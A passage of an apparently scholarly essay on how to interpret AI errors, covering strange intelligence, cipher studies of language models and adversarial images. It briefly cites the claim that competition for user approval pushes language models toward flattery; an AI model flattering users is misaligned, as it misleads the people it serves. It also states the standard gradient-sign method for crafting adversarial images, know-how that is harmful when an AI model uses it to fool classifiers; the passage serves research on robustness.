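The main objection to this approach is that someone can always find another auxiliary factor to excuse a failure. Each added factor lowers the likelihood ratio, and someone who can add them at will can always bring it down to 1, so that no failure counts as evidence of a difference.

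Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for blaming a model's failure on a task demand. The demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Asking for grammatical judgements meets both, because the models do better without the question and speaking grammatically doesn't require the ability to judge sentences. If the excuse is interference, researchers must also be able to isolate the competent mechanism from whatever disrupts it. Otherwise, an ability described as "suppressed" might just be unreliable.

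The condition about performance is easy to apply, because researchers can remove the demand and see whether performance changes. The excuse for the number grids doesn't meet this condition yet, because no one has tested it. The condition about independence is harder to apply. Lewis and Mitchell think their test is meant to measure whether a system grasps what "next" means in an unfamiliar order, while Webb and colleagues treat finding positions as a separate skill. No experiment can settle where an ability ends if the two sides define it differently. Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal.

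Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking inside the model to see whether a failure comes from the parts that produce its successes or from somewhere else. Neither side in the alphabet dispute did this.

An excuse for a model's error deserves more trust if it makes a prediction that could have failed, as Hu and Frank's did. Researchers' help also must not do the task for the model. Lewis and Mitchell point out that the code turned many of the letter problems into arithmetic and worked less well on problems such as sorting, where arithmetic is less useful. The code may therefore have replaced some of the reasoning it was supposed to reveal.

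A fair procedure must also be able to find real differences. Firestone's example was judging whether two shapes are the same, which some networks could not learn. Funke and colleagues later taught this task to a deeper network, but they did find a difference in another task. They trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it got 99.95% right, compared with 88% for people. When the lines changed colour, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people scored 91% with white lines instead of black.

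## The view that AI systems are competent in a different way

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to keep combining abilities and failures as oddly as Funke and colleagues' outline-judging network did. They call such systems "strange intelligences". They think a competent system that works differently from a person should make some mistakes that people don't, so a bizarre error need not mean that the system is incompetent or that the test was unfair.

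### Familiar and strange intelligence

An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel admit that this definition is human-centred, but they prefer an openly human standard to one that only seems objective. "Strange" is therefore a relative term, like "foreign", and not a criticism. Strangeness also comes in degrees, since a dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's.

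A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same cognitive mechanisms people use. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking with them, measures only outward familiarity.

Schwitzgebel argues in a blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), that we should expect AI systems to make strange errors. The world is too complicated for any limited mind to work out fully, so every mind relies on simplified models and shortcuts. A mind with different shortcuts will fail in different places. In 2016 AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go by four games to one. It won partly with moves that no skilled person would have played, and in the game it lost it made mistakes that experts know to avoid. Schwitzgebel adds that people have arranged their surroundings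 to suit human eyesight, with lane markings and headlights, for example, so a self-driving car has to use roads designed for a different kind of vision.

### Against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. They argue that ranking intelligence by a single number requires arbitrary choices about which types of task to include and how much weight to give each.

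Suppose that a model scores 90 in mathematics and 30 on picture puzzles, while a person scores 50 and 95. If mathematics has weight w and picture puzzles have weight 1 − w, then

model's total = 90w + 30(1 − w)

person's total = 50w + 95(1 − w)

The model scores higher overall if w is above about 0.62, and the person does if w is lower. With equal weights, the person scores higher. But if someone splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, and the scores in each match the overall mathematics scores, the model scores higher with equal weights.

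Some comparisons still hold despite this argument. A system that does better on every task will rank higher whatever the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes machine intelligence as "not directly comparable to human intelligence", but also writes that AI keeps becoming more intelligent. These views are consistent if newer systems improve on nearly every task. Pachocki also points out that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability.

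As a compromise, *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes representing each mind as a point in a space. The overall size of the point's coordinates would measure the mind's competence, and the point's distance from the human point would measure how alien the mind is. This usefully separates being different from being worse, but both numbers depend on how the researcher chooses and scales the axes, so the same objection applies. A single score would be less arbitrary if systems that did well on one task nearly always did well on the others, but whether they do is a statistical question.

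### What one error or one score can show

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an egregious error reveals only a blind spot. Likewise, an excellent score on something like an IQ test does not prove broad ability.

If an AI system finds different tasks easy than people do, we can't infer from one silly mistake that it will fail at everything people find harder, or from one brilliant result that it will succeed at everything they find easier. Those inferences would work if tasks had a single order of difficulty, and anyone who failed one task also failed every harder one. IQ scores may go with wider abilities in people, but that doesn't show that they would in AI systems.

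Comparing AI systems' nonhuman errors to optical illusions leaves out that people can correct for illusions. Someone who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion still sees unequal lines, but can measure them and trust the ruler. A blind spot does much less damage to general competence if the system can detect it and work around it, so it is worth testing both whether a system makes the mistake and how it responds to a warning.

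### Strange error

Strange mistakes also cause practical problems, even in systems that make few of them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, define a strange error by two properties:

- Subtlety: the error results from a change to the input that people don't notice or think irrelevant to the task.
- Radicality: people who knew the right answer would find the error wildly wrong.

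Strange errors can also happen without a deliberate adversarial example, as when a classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph. They are hard to foresee because a network's measure of similarity differs from a person's. People expect someone who misidentifies an elephant to say something like "hippopotamus", but a network may rank the labels so differently that "hippopotamus" comes second for a cube. The radicality of these errors makes it hard to guess what the mistake will be. It is also hard to guess when one will happen, because the errors are subtle.

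Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that counting a system's past errors is not enough to tell us how far to trust it. They imagine an oncologist and a medical AI disagreeing about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. The oncologist gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right, and the AI gets 990 right. The example fits their argument poorly, because they concede that a yes-or-no question may leave no room for a radically wrong answer. If the two err independently, the AI will be right in about 84% of their disagreements (0.99 × 0.05 against 0.01 × 0.95), however odd its mistakes are. The better reason for caution is that the 99% is an average, and if nobody knows what triggers the errors, nobody can tell whether this patient is an exception. When there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, ten wildly wrong answers could also do more harm than fifty that are nearly right.

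Strange errors also make it harder to assign blame. We usually blame people for harm if they knew it was likely, or if they neglected an inquiry that would have told them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that no inquiry could reveal the nature of strange errors beforehand until someone has a theory of what causes them. They therefore recommend exploring ways to compensate victims without finding someone at fault. Developers would still be responsible for ordinary errors, and for ignoring the fact that strange ones occur. The defence that a strange error was unforeseeable should weaken over time, because once researchers have published a way to produce a certain kind of error, a developer who doesn't test for it has neglected an inquiry.

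The philosopher Paul Humphreys has suggested accepting only models whose answers never stray too far from the truth. If g(x) is a model's answer to input x, d is how different people judge two answers to be, and δ is the permitted limit, the rule is

d(g(x), correct answer for x) ≤ δ for every x

Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two problems with the rule. No amount of testing can cover every case, and the rule could lead people to reject an accurate model in favour of a less accurate one whose mistakes look more familiar.

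### Contents unlike ours

An AI system might also differ from people in what its outputs mean. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a system that searches huge collections of records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent spell of high pressure. An undiscovered disease may link these, but the cause could be something that fits none of our categories. People could then look for the nearest concept of their own, or they could adopt a new word for the system's category, in which case they would need to find out what determines the word's meaning.

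If this is possible, some apparent errors might be mistranslations. Perhaps "gibbon", as a classifier uses it, doesn't mean gibbon, and the altered panda does belong to the category. This reasoning could excuse any wrong answer, so it needs a limit. Cappelen and Dever give the example of someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because that is what quartz crystals mean in rocks. Anyone who proposes an alien meaning has to explain how it could play the roles that meanings play, such as allowing us to assess whether an action is rational. In the panda's case, the ordinary translation is hard to improve on, since developers trained the classifier to apply "gibbon" to gibbons and it usually does.

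Cappelen and Dever argue only that alien contents are possible. They call the AI systems they discuss "fundamentally different, but not alien", partly because people built them to make distinctions that people find useful.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose a way to look for alien concepts inside language models. Researchers would find an internal pattern that recurs across many contexts, alter it to check that the model's behaviour changes in a specific way, and only then ask whether any human concept describes it. The paper is a research plan and does not report finding such a pattern. They point out that most existing methods start from a human concept, such as truth or refusal, so it is unsurprising that these methods mostly find familiar ones. They also argue mathematically that a network's states can be divided up in more ways than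 finite descriptions can express. But the same is true of a brain if we treat its states as continuous, so the argument gives no special reason to expect alien concepts in machines. And if no description fits a pattern, people may just not have thought of the right one yet.

### Whether strange behaviour shows a strange mind

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reason mainly from how AI systems are made to how they fail. AI systems have a different architecture from brains, did not evolve, and get their goals from their makers, so they should fail in different ways. Reasoning in the other direction, from strange errors to strange mechanisms, is riskier, as one of their own examples shows. Some people can name the day of the week for any date across several centuries, and although this ability looks strange, a human brain produces it.

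It is also unclear how closely two mechanisms must match to count as the same. Silicon chips and neurons are made of different materials, but they could carry out similar steps. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), Buckner notes that image-recognition networks and the visual cortex of monkeys seem to extract the same kinds of features at comparable stages of processing. So a system with an unfamiliar origin may still process information in a familiar way.

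### Competent methods and lucky ones

Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe classifiers fooled by adversarial images as "responding reasonably, but using an alien reasoning process". They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that the patterns in such images also help predict the labels of ordinary photographs. But a network can respond consistently to a useful pattern without responding reasonably. Buckner argues that some of these patterns may be artefacts, which are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Artefacts are neither random noise nor features of the things in the picture.

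A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who understands this Doppler effect can use it to work out the train's speed. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When engineers approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but is a misleading guide to the signal's height, so it might help a doctor time heartbeats but could cause a serious mistake in setting a pacemaker's voltage.

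Other patterns that people can't see may be real. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so bird plumage that looks dull to us may look striking to them.

A good track record can't separate these cases. Buckner borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that time fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". One reason to trust "green" is that evolution shaped our senses to notice features that helped our ancestors survive, but networks have no such history. Buckner suggests classifying the features that networks use and finding out which designs and settings produce each kind. Researchers could also train networks in many ways on the same data, since a feature that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact. This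 check works only if they vary the setting that causes the artefact, and they may not know which one that is.

Another answer is that a method is competent relative to a range of goals and environments, as in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of intelligence. A bad method that usually works is then competent only within a narrow range. For example, the network that judged outlines was excellent for lines of one colour but poor for outlines in general. This answer fits Millière and Rathkopf's warning against mechanistic chauvinism. But researchers have to state the range they care about before they run the test, or a defender of the system can narrow it after every failure.

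### Whether the view can be refuted

If strange intelligences are brilliant at some things and foolish at others, both their successes and their failures seem to confirm the view. Defenders can reply that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject only conclusions based on a small range of tasks, so failures across many unrelated tasks would still be evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further in defending AI systems, arguing that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and understanding. They still accept that a system can perform too badly to count as having an ability, just as a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes is not of Olympic standard. They set the bar no higher than the performance of an eight-year-old. An early model that produced workable plans for only 1% of simple block-stacking puzzles, against 78% for people,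 plausibly fell below that bar, though they add that its successor did much better. They reject the further argument that errors in very easy cases show a lack of understanding even when the overall success rate is good.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. So far the prediction has held, as the results on Zhang and colleagues' picture puzzles show. But someone who thinks models lack understanding would have predicted the same failures. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to identify the unfamiliar method and use it to predict a system's answers to new questions, including some that people get wrong and the system gets right.

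## The view that errors record how a system was trained

Researchers who take a fourth view try to predict a system's errors without first identifying its method. They ask what problem its developers trained it to solve, and then look for tasks where habits suited to that problem would get in the way. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues, applied this approach to language models. ("Autoregression" here means predicting the next word from the words before it.) The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), compares the models' errors to human back pain. The mammalian spine evolved for walking on four legs, but people use it to walk on two.

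### Three predicted influences

McCoy and colleagues describe a training problem by its task, its examples and the machinery available. For a standard language model, these are next-word prediction, Internet text and a kind of neural network called a transformer. They reasoned that such a system would be sensitive to how common a piece of text is, even in tasks where that should make no difference. They predicted three influences on accuracy:

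- Task probability is how often the task turns up in the training text.
- Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text.
- Input probability is how likely the text of the question is. They expected this to matter less often, because networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

The predictions are only that some items will be harder than others, not that models can't do the hard ones. A prompt that raises scores on both the easier and harder items therefore doesn't refute them unless it also closes the gap.

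### The cipher experiments

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The decoder counts back by the size of the shift, and this method works for any shift and any message. We would expect a person who decoded one message with a shift of 13 to manage a shift of 12 as well.

A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12, partly because people on puzzle forums use it to hide hints. The next most common shifts are 1, the simplest, and 3, which Julius Caesar used. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages at each of these shifts, but under 3% at every other shift.

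McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the answer by encoding three kinds of message, all with a shift of 13. The messages were ordinary news sentences ("Are they now building a bridge of their own?"), grammatical but odd sentences ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and the odd sentences with their words shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it encoded messages instead, which varied the probability of the input, the gap was smaller. It encoded 21% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 11% of the shuffled ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The weaker effect of the input is good evidence for the theory, because McCoy and colleagues had derived it from their analysis and most people would not have guessed it.

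The study covered five models and 11 tasks. Reversing a list of words gave a similar result, with GPT-4 scoring 97% when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. In Pig Latin, a children's code, people disagree about whether to add "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay" to a word that starts with a vowel. The models tended to be more accurate at writing the versions that appear more often online, even though the versions differ by only a letter or so in a minority of words.

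The wrong answers also fit the theory. Given a message about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 replied with "To be or not to be, that is the question". A system that cannot decode the letters but still has to produce text will tend to produce text that is common in its training data.

### How a likely sentence overrides the letters

McCoy and colleagues explain these effects with Bayes' rule:

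P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the letters. The second, the prior, is how likely that answer is as a piece of text. Only one answer fits a coded message, so the prior would make no difference to a perfect decoder. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect, and it gives some probability to answers that don't fit.

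One of the coded messages read "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". In the cipher the two words differ by a single letter, "punagrq" against "punatrq". Suppose that the rest of the sentence makes "changed" 200 times as likely as "chanted". The result then depends on how reliably the model reads the letters (the figures are invented for illustration):

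| Reading of the letters | Chance of "punagrq" if the word is "chanted" | Chance of "punagrq" if the word is "changed" | Resulting probability of "chanted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.001 | 83% |
| Poor | 0.60 | 0.02 | 13% |

In the last row, the letters favour "chanted" by 30 to 1, but the prior favours "changed" by 200 to 1, so the model gives the wrong word. If the message had contained "changed" and the letters had favoured it by 30 to 1, the combined odds for it would have been 6,000 to 1. A model that reads letters poorly can therefore do well on likely sentences and badly on unlikely ones. The model reads letters less accurately when the shift is rare, because it has seen fewer examples of that shift, and the prior then has more influence. When McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sentences with one word changed in this way, the models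 gave the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

People make a similar kind of error when they miss typos in familiar phrases, apparently for the same reason. They glance at the letters, and their expectations fill in the rest. But someone decoding a cipher can write down one letter at a time and recheck any result that seems odd, which makes the reading nearly perfect and removes the influence of expectations. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than language models, partly because people can apply an explicit procedure. They did not give people the same ciphers, though, so the size of the difference is unknown.

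### Models trained on correct answers

If errors come from the training objective, a new objective should change them. Developers now further train language models on problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and reward correct answers. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that models trained this way learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate calculations.

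McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but it came back when they made the tasks harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when every word in the list began with "i". The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% for the likeliest messages and 47% for the least likely.

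The length of o1's hidden reasoning differed between tasks even when its accuracy was nearly the same. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task.

Later tests suggest that the rarity of a shift now matters much less. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested o3-mini, which OpenAI released in early 2025, on all 25 shifts. With a simple step-by-step prompt, it decoded 93.6% of words at its lowest reasoning setting and 98.4% at its highest. Even if it made no mistakes on the three common shifts, it must have averaged about 93% or more on the other 22. Each item was a single seven-letter word, which made the test easier than McCoy and colleagues', but that can hardly explain a rise from under 3%. But Chen and colleagues used only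 strings that an older language model rated as likely, so their test can't show whether unlikely answers are still harder.

*CipherBank* (2025) offers a hint that errors record how a system was trained. It sorted the decoding errors of several models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that all the models often got names wrong in two of the ciphers. The theory predicts this because a name is harder to guess from its context than an ordinary word, but names may be difficult for other reasons too.

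Rarity still seems to matter in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in widely used languages and in five obscure ones, and supplied documentation for the obscure ones. The best models, which included GPT-5.4, solved every problem in Python. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even when it could run and correct its programs. But the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so a skilled human programmer would struggle too. The scores also don't follow rarity closely. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 public projects on GitHub, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, which may matter more than how many public projects there are.

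Models may also favor likely answers when they count. In the 2024 study, they were often more accurate when the number of words in a list was a multiple of ten, and such numbers are common in text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items in a row. Once a model lost count, its larger errors tended to be round numbers. Turning reasoning on didn't change how far the median model could count. These results fit the theory, but people who lose count also guess round numbers, and a model might do so because a round number is a sensible way to express an estimate.

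Models can also fall back on familiar facts when asked to assume something else. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small reward-trained models on problems whose premises contradicted what the models had memorised. One model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the other's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper attributes this to the models reciting stored knowledge. In Bayesian terms, the stored fact acts as a prior strong enough to override the premise.

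Rewarding correct answers has greatly weakened one part of the signature, the advantage of common tasks, at least for simple procedures. The advantage of likely answers was still large in o1, and the later cipher tests did not directly vary how likely the answers were. Some of this advantage will probably persist, because reward training starts from a network that has already learned to predict text.

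### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, extends this way of thinking from particular errors to the whole character of a mind. He points out that a zebra can run within an hour or so of its birth, which it can't have learned from scratch, so evolution must have built much of the ability into its brain. Language models get their starting point from human documents instead, a stage he calls "our crappy evolution". The results are "ghosts", imperfect statistical copies of what people have written.

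In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists three pressures on language models. Predicting text makes a model an imitator, rewards for solving problems encourage it to guess what a task requires, and competition for users' approval encourages flattery. This suggests that different stages of training should leave different kinds of error, so a flattering answer and a misread cipher may have different causes.

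Karpathy also uses these pressures to explain why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal has to cope with many tasks, and failing at any one of them can kill it, while a model can stay in use even if it can't count the r's in "strawberry". This difference is plausible as a matter of degree, but evolution leaves gaps too. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, since their ancestors never needed to. Karpathy offers an interpretation rather than an experiment, and he leaves open whether further training will make ghosts more or less like animals.

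### What training explains, and what it doesn't

The strongest evidence for this view comes from comparisons within a single model. GPT-4 decoded text shifted by 13 letters but failed when the shift was 12, although its architecture was the same and both tasks need the same steps. The frequency of each cipher in Internet text can explain this difference, but architecture alone can't. Frequency can also explain why models from several companies did unusually well at a shift of 13.

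Frequency explains which shifts the models failed at, but not why they learned separate habits for separate shifts when one rule would have covered all 25. A person who had seen many examples of one shift would probably work out the rule. The models might have failed to do so because of their objective, the text they learned from or the way transformers learn. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, although it too was trained largely on text prediction, so this training does not force a model to learn each shift separately.

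The main weakness of the view is that these three factors usually vary together. All five models in the 2024 study were trained to predict the next word in Internet text, and the study included no similar network with a different objective for comparison. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favour likely sentences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better at common tasks. The "embers" may therefore come from statistical learning in general rather than next-word prediction.

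The comparison with o1 does not settle this, because o1 differs from earlier models in both its long chains of reasoning and its reward training. McCoy and colleagues had already found that GPT-4, with no new training, decoded substantially better when asked to work step by step, so some of o1's improvement may have come from the extra steps.

The theory was also too flexible, because it could have explained almost any mixture of successes and errors by o1. McCoy and colleagues attribute the successes to reward training and the remaining errors to text prediction. A stricter test would be to predict how fast the gap between likely and unlikely answers should shrink as developers add reward training, with the network and the amount of reasoning held fixed. To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers must train different networks on the same examples, which they have mostly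 done with image classifiers.

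## Do adversarial images exploit real features, and do people respond to them?

When a classifier labels a slightly altered picture of a panda "gibbon", it may have detected a faint trace of gibbon that people overlook, or there may be no such trace. If the trace is real, the error looks less like the façade that Goodfellow and colleagues described and more like an unfamiliar kind of competence. Researchers can test this with image classifiers because they can compute which small change will cause an error, then train new networks on the altered pictures. They can also show the pictures to people, since a real pattern might affect what people see.

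### How to make an adversarial image

Goodfellow and colleagues' method fits in one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the list of pixel values and L, called the loss, is the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the same small amount, ε. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step. Most later studies use projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit.

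A simple linear classifier shows how tiny changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and the total for one picture is 0.5. Changing a single value by 8/255 of the brightness range moves the total by only about 0.0003. But changing all 3,072 values by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the total, reduces it by 0.96 to −0.46, so the classifier no longer answers "panda". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same step and weights would move the total by 47.

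Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear over such short distances for the same thing to happen. This explains why small changes can have large effects, but not why a network should give weight to patterns that people can't see.

### Useful patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

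average of y · f(x) > 0

and it is robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker adds the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct class on ordinary images but can mislead the classifier under attack. Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.8 for a feature that detects ears and 0.3 for one that detects a faint pattern. If an attacker can lower the first average by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, the ear feature still averages 0.7, but the faint pattern averages −0.2 and points to the wrong class.

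To show that such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. Train a classifier in the normal way.
2. For each training picture, pick a wrong class, either at random or by a fixed rule (every cat becomes a dog, say).
3. Alter the picture slightly until the classifier gives it the wrong label. A person still sees a cat.
4. Relabel the picture with the wrong class.
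5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on real, unaltered photographs with their true labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on real Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen by rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

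(Restricted ImageNet is a cut-down version of ImageNet.)

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most convincing, because a network that learned from the visible content there would get almost every real picture wrong, calling cats dogs, for example. To do as well as it did, the new network must have learned something from the alterations that also occurs in real pictures of the class.

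On this account, a classifier uses non-robust features because its training objective rewards only accuracy. Training does not favor ears over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well. The account also explains why an image made to fool one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures, and the kinds that learned most from them were also the ones the original attack fooled most often.

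### Adversarial images that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other adversarial images contain no such pattern. The method looks for a change that makes one network give the wrong label while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, keep giving the right one. It does so by minimising

loss of the target network on the wrong label + average loss of the other ten on the right label

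The resulting images fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary adversarial images fooled the newly trained one 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on the new images got 2.5% of real pictures right, against 23.7% for one trained on ordinary adversarial images. The first network had learned the visible content instead, and called cats dogs because cats were labelled that way in its training data.

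Bugs can arise even when the data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes nearly large enough to turn either colour into mid-grey. The trained network flipped its answer after changes about a ninetieth of that size, because it had memorised the wrong labels. It was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised those labels.

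Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial image exploits a useful feature. They argued that as long as some images do, fixing a network's bugs won't remove the problem. The two results are compatible, so the important question is how common each kind of adversarial image is.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often successful attacks exploit quirks of one network rather than something that networks share. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with different starting weights and checked whether the altered picture also changed the outputs of those four. They counted an attack as a bug if it barely changed those outputs. When pixel values could change by at most 1/255, bugs made up 64.3% of successful attacks by the loosest of three cut-offs and 23.1% by the strictest. At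 8/255, they made up 0.2% or less. The faintest alterations therefore often exploit quirks of one network, while somewhat larger ones nearly always exploit something shared.

A feature that the networks share could still be a quirk of their design rather than a fact about pandas or gibbons, because the four extra networks had the same design as the one under attack. Crawford and colleagues also found a limit to the idea that the fault lies in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had made a second training set meant to contain only robust features. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network on such a set in the normal way, it got 42.2% of its answers right under attacks of 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255. A network trained directly on adversarial images (adversarial training) got 61.6% right at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the normally trained network had built new non-robust features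 out of supposedly robust data, so which features exist depends partly on how a network processes its input.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a real feature should be useful for more than one way of learning. They extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers and tried them on three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden patches of a picture. They scored each kind of feature by the accuracy it gave, as a share of the accuracy from whole pictures. In the worst case across these methods and ordinary classification, robust features scored 0.791 on CIFAR-10 and non-robust ones 0.307. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts, which fits Buckner's suspicion that some of them are artefacts. But since the features came from classifiers, other methods may have non-robust features of their own.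 The result shows that the classifiers' non-robust features are useful for fewer ways of learning, but such features can still be true regularities of the photographs.

### Too many features in too little space

Another explanation is that the weakness comes from how a network stores features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the common assumption that each feature is a direction in the network's internal activity. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold 100 features if their directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. It works because an ordinary input activates only a few features at a time, so the overlaps cause little interference.

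An attacker can make the interference add up. If the network holds features with directions f₁, f₂ and so on, and an attack raises each by a small amount δᵢ, the false signal in a target feature is

δ₁(f₁ · f_target) + δ₂(f₂ · f_target) + …

Suppose that 50 unrelated features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.1, and the attack raises each by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to "gibbon", but together they add 0.5. The attack can do this at every layer. Small changes add up inside the network as they did in the linear example. This would explain why adversarial changes look like noise, because they activate dozens of features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

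Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in tiny networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. As they increased the superposition, the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the superposition. Their evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, was only indirect. A standard tool for separating features reconstructed the internal activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests that their features overlapped less. Adversarial pictures also activated up to 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. Nobody yet knows how to change superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis can't say how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

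Superposition and non-robust features may be related. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi gave the same kind of tiny network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to pack. The result is neat but not very surprising, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and Elimadi scaled the attack to the whole input, so it could easily swamp a weak feature. The weak features also weren't useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because the network's task was to reproduce its input and they didn't predict any label.

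If superposition is the main cause, a network may give the wrong answer even though the picture contains no useful features of the wrong class, because the signal for that class appears only inside the network. The error would then result from limited capacity. People may well face a similar limit, since a brain also has a finite number of neurons, so this explanation alone doesn't show that networks are unlike us.

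### How much of image space counts as a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all possible images that a network labels "cat" with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from random static and adjusted the pixels until the probability passed 0.9.

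They then estimated how many independent directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along each direction, one estimate, the participation ratio, is
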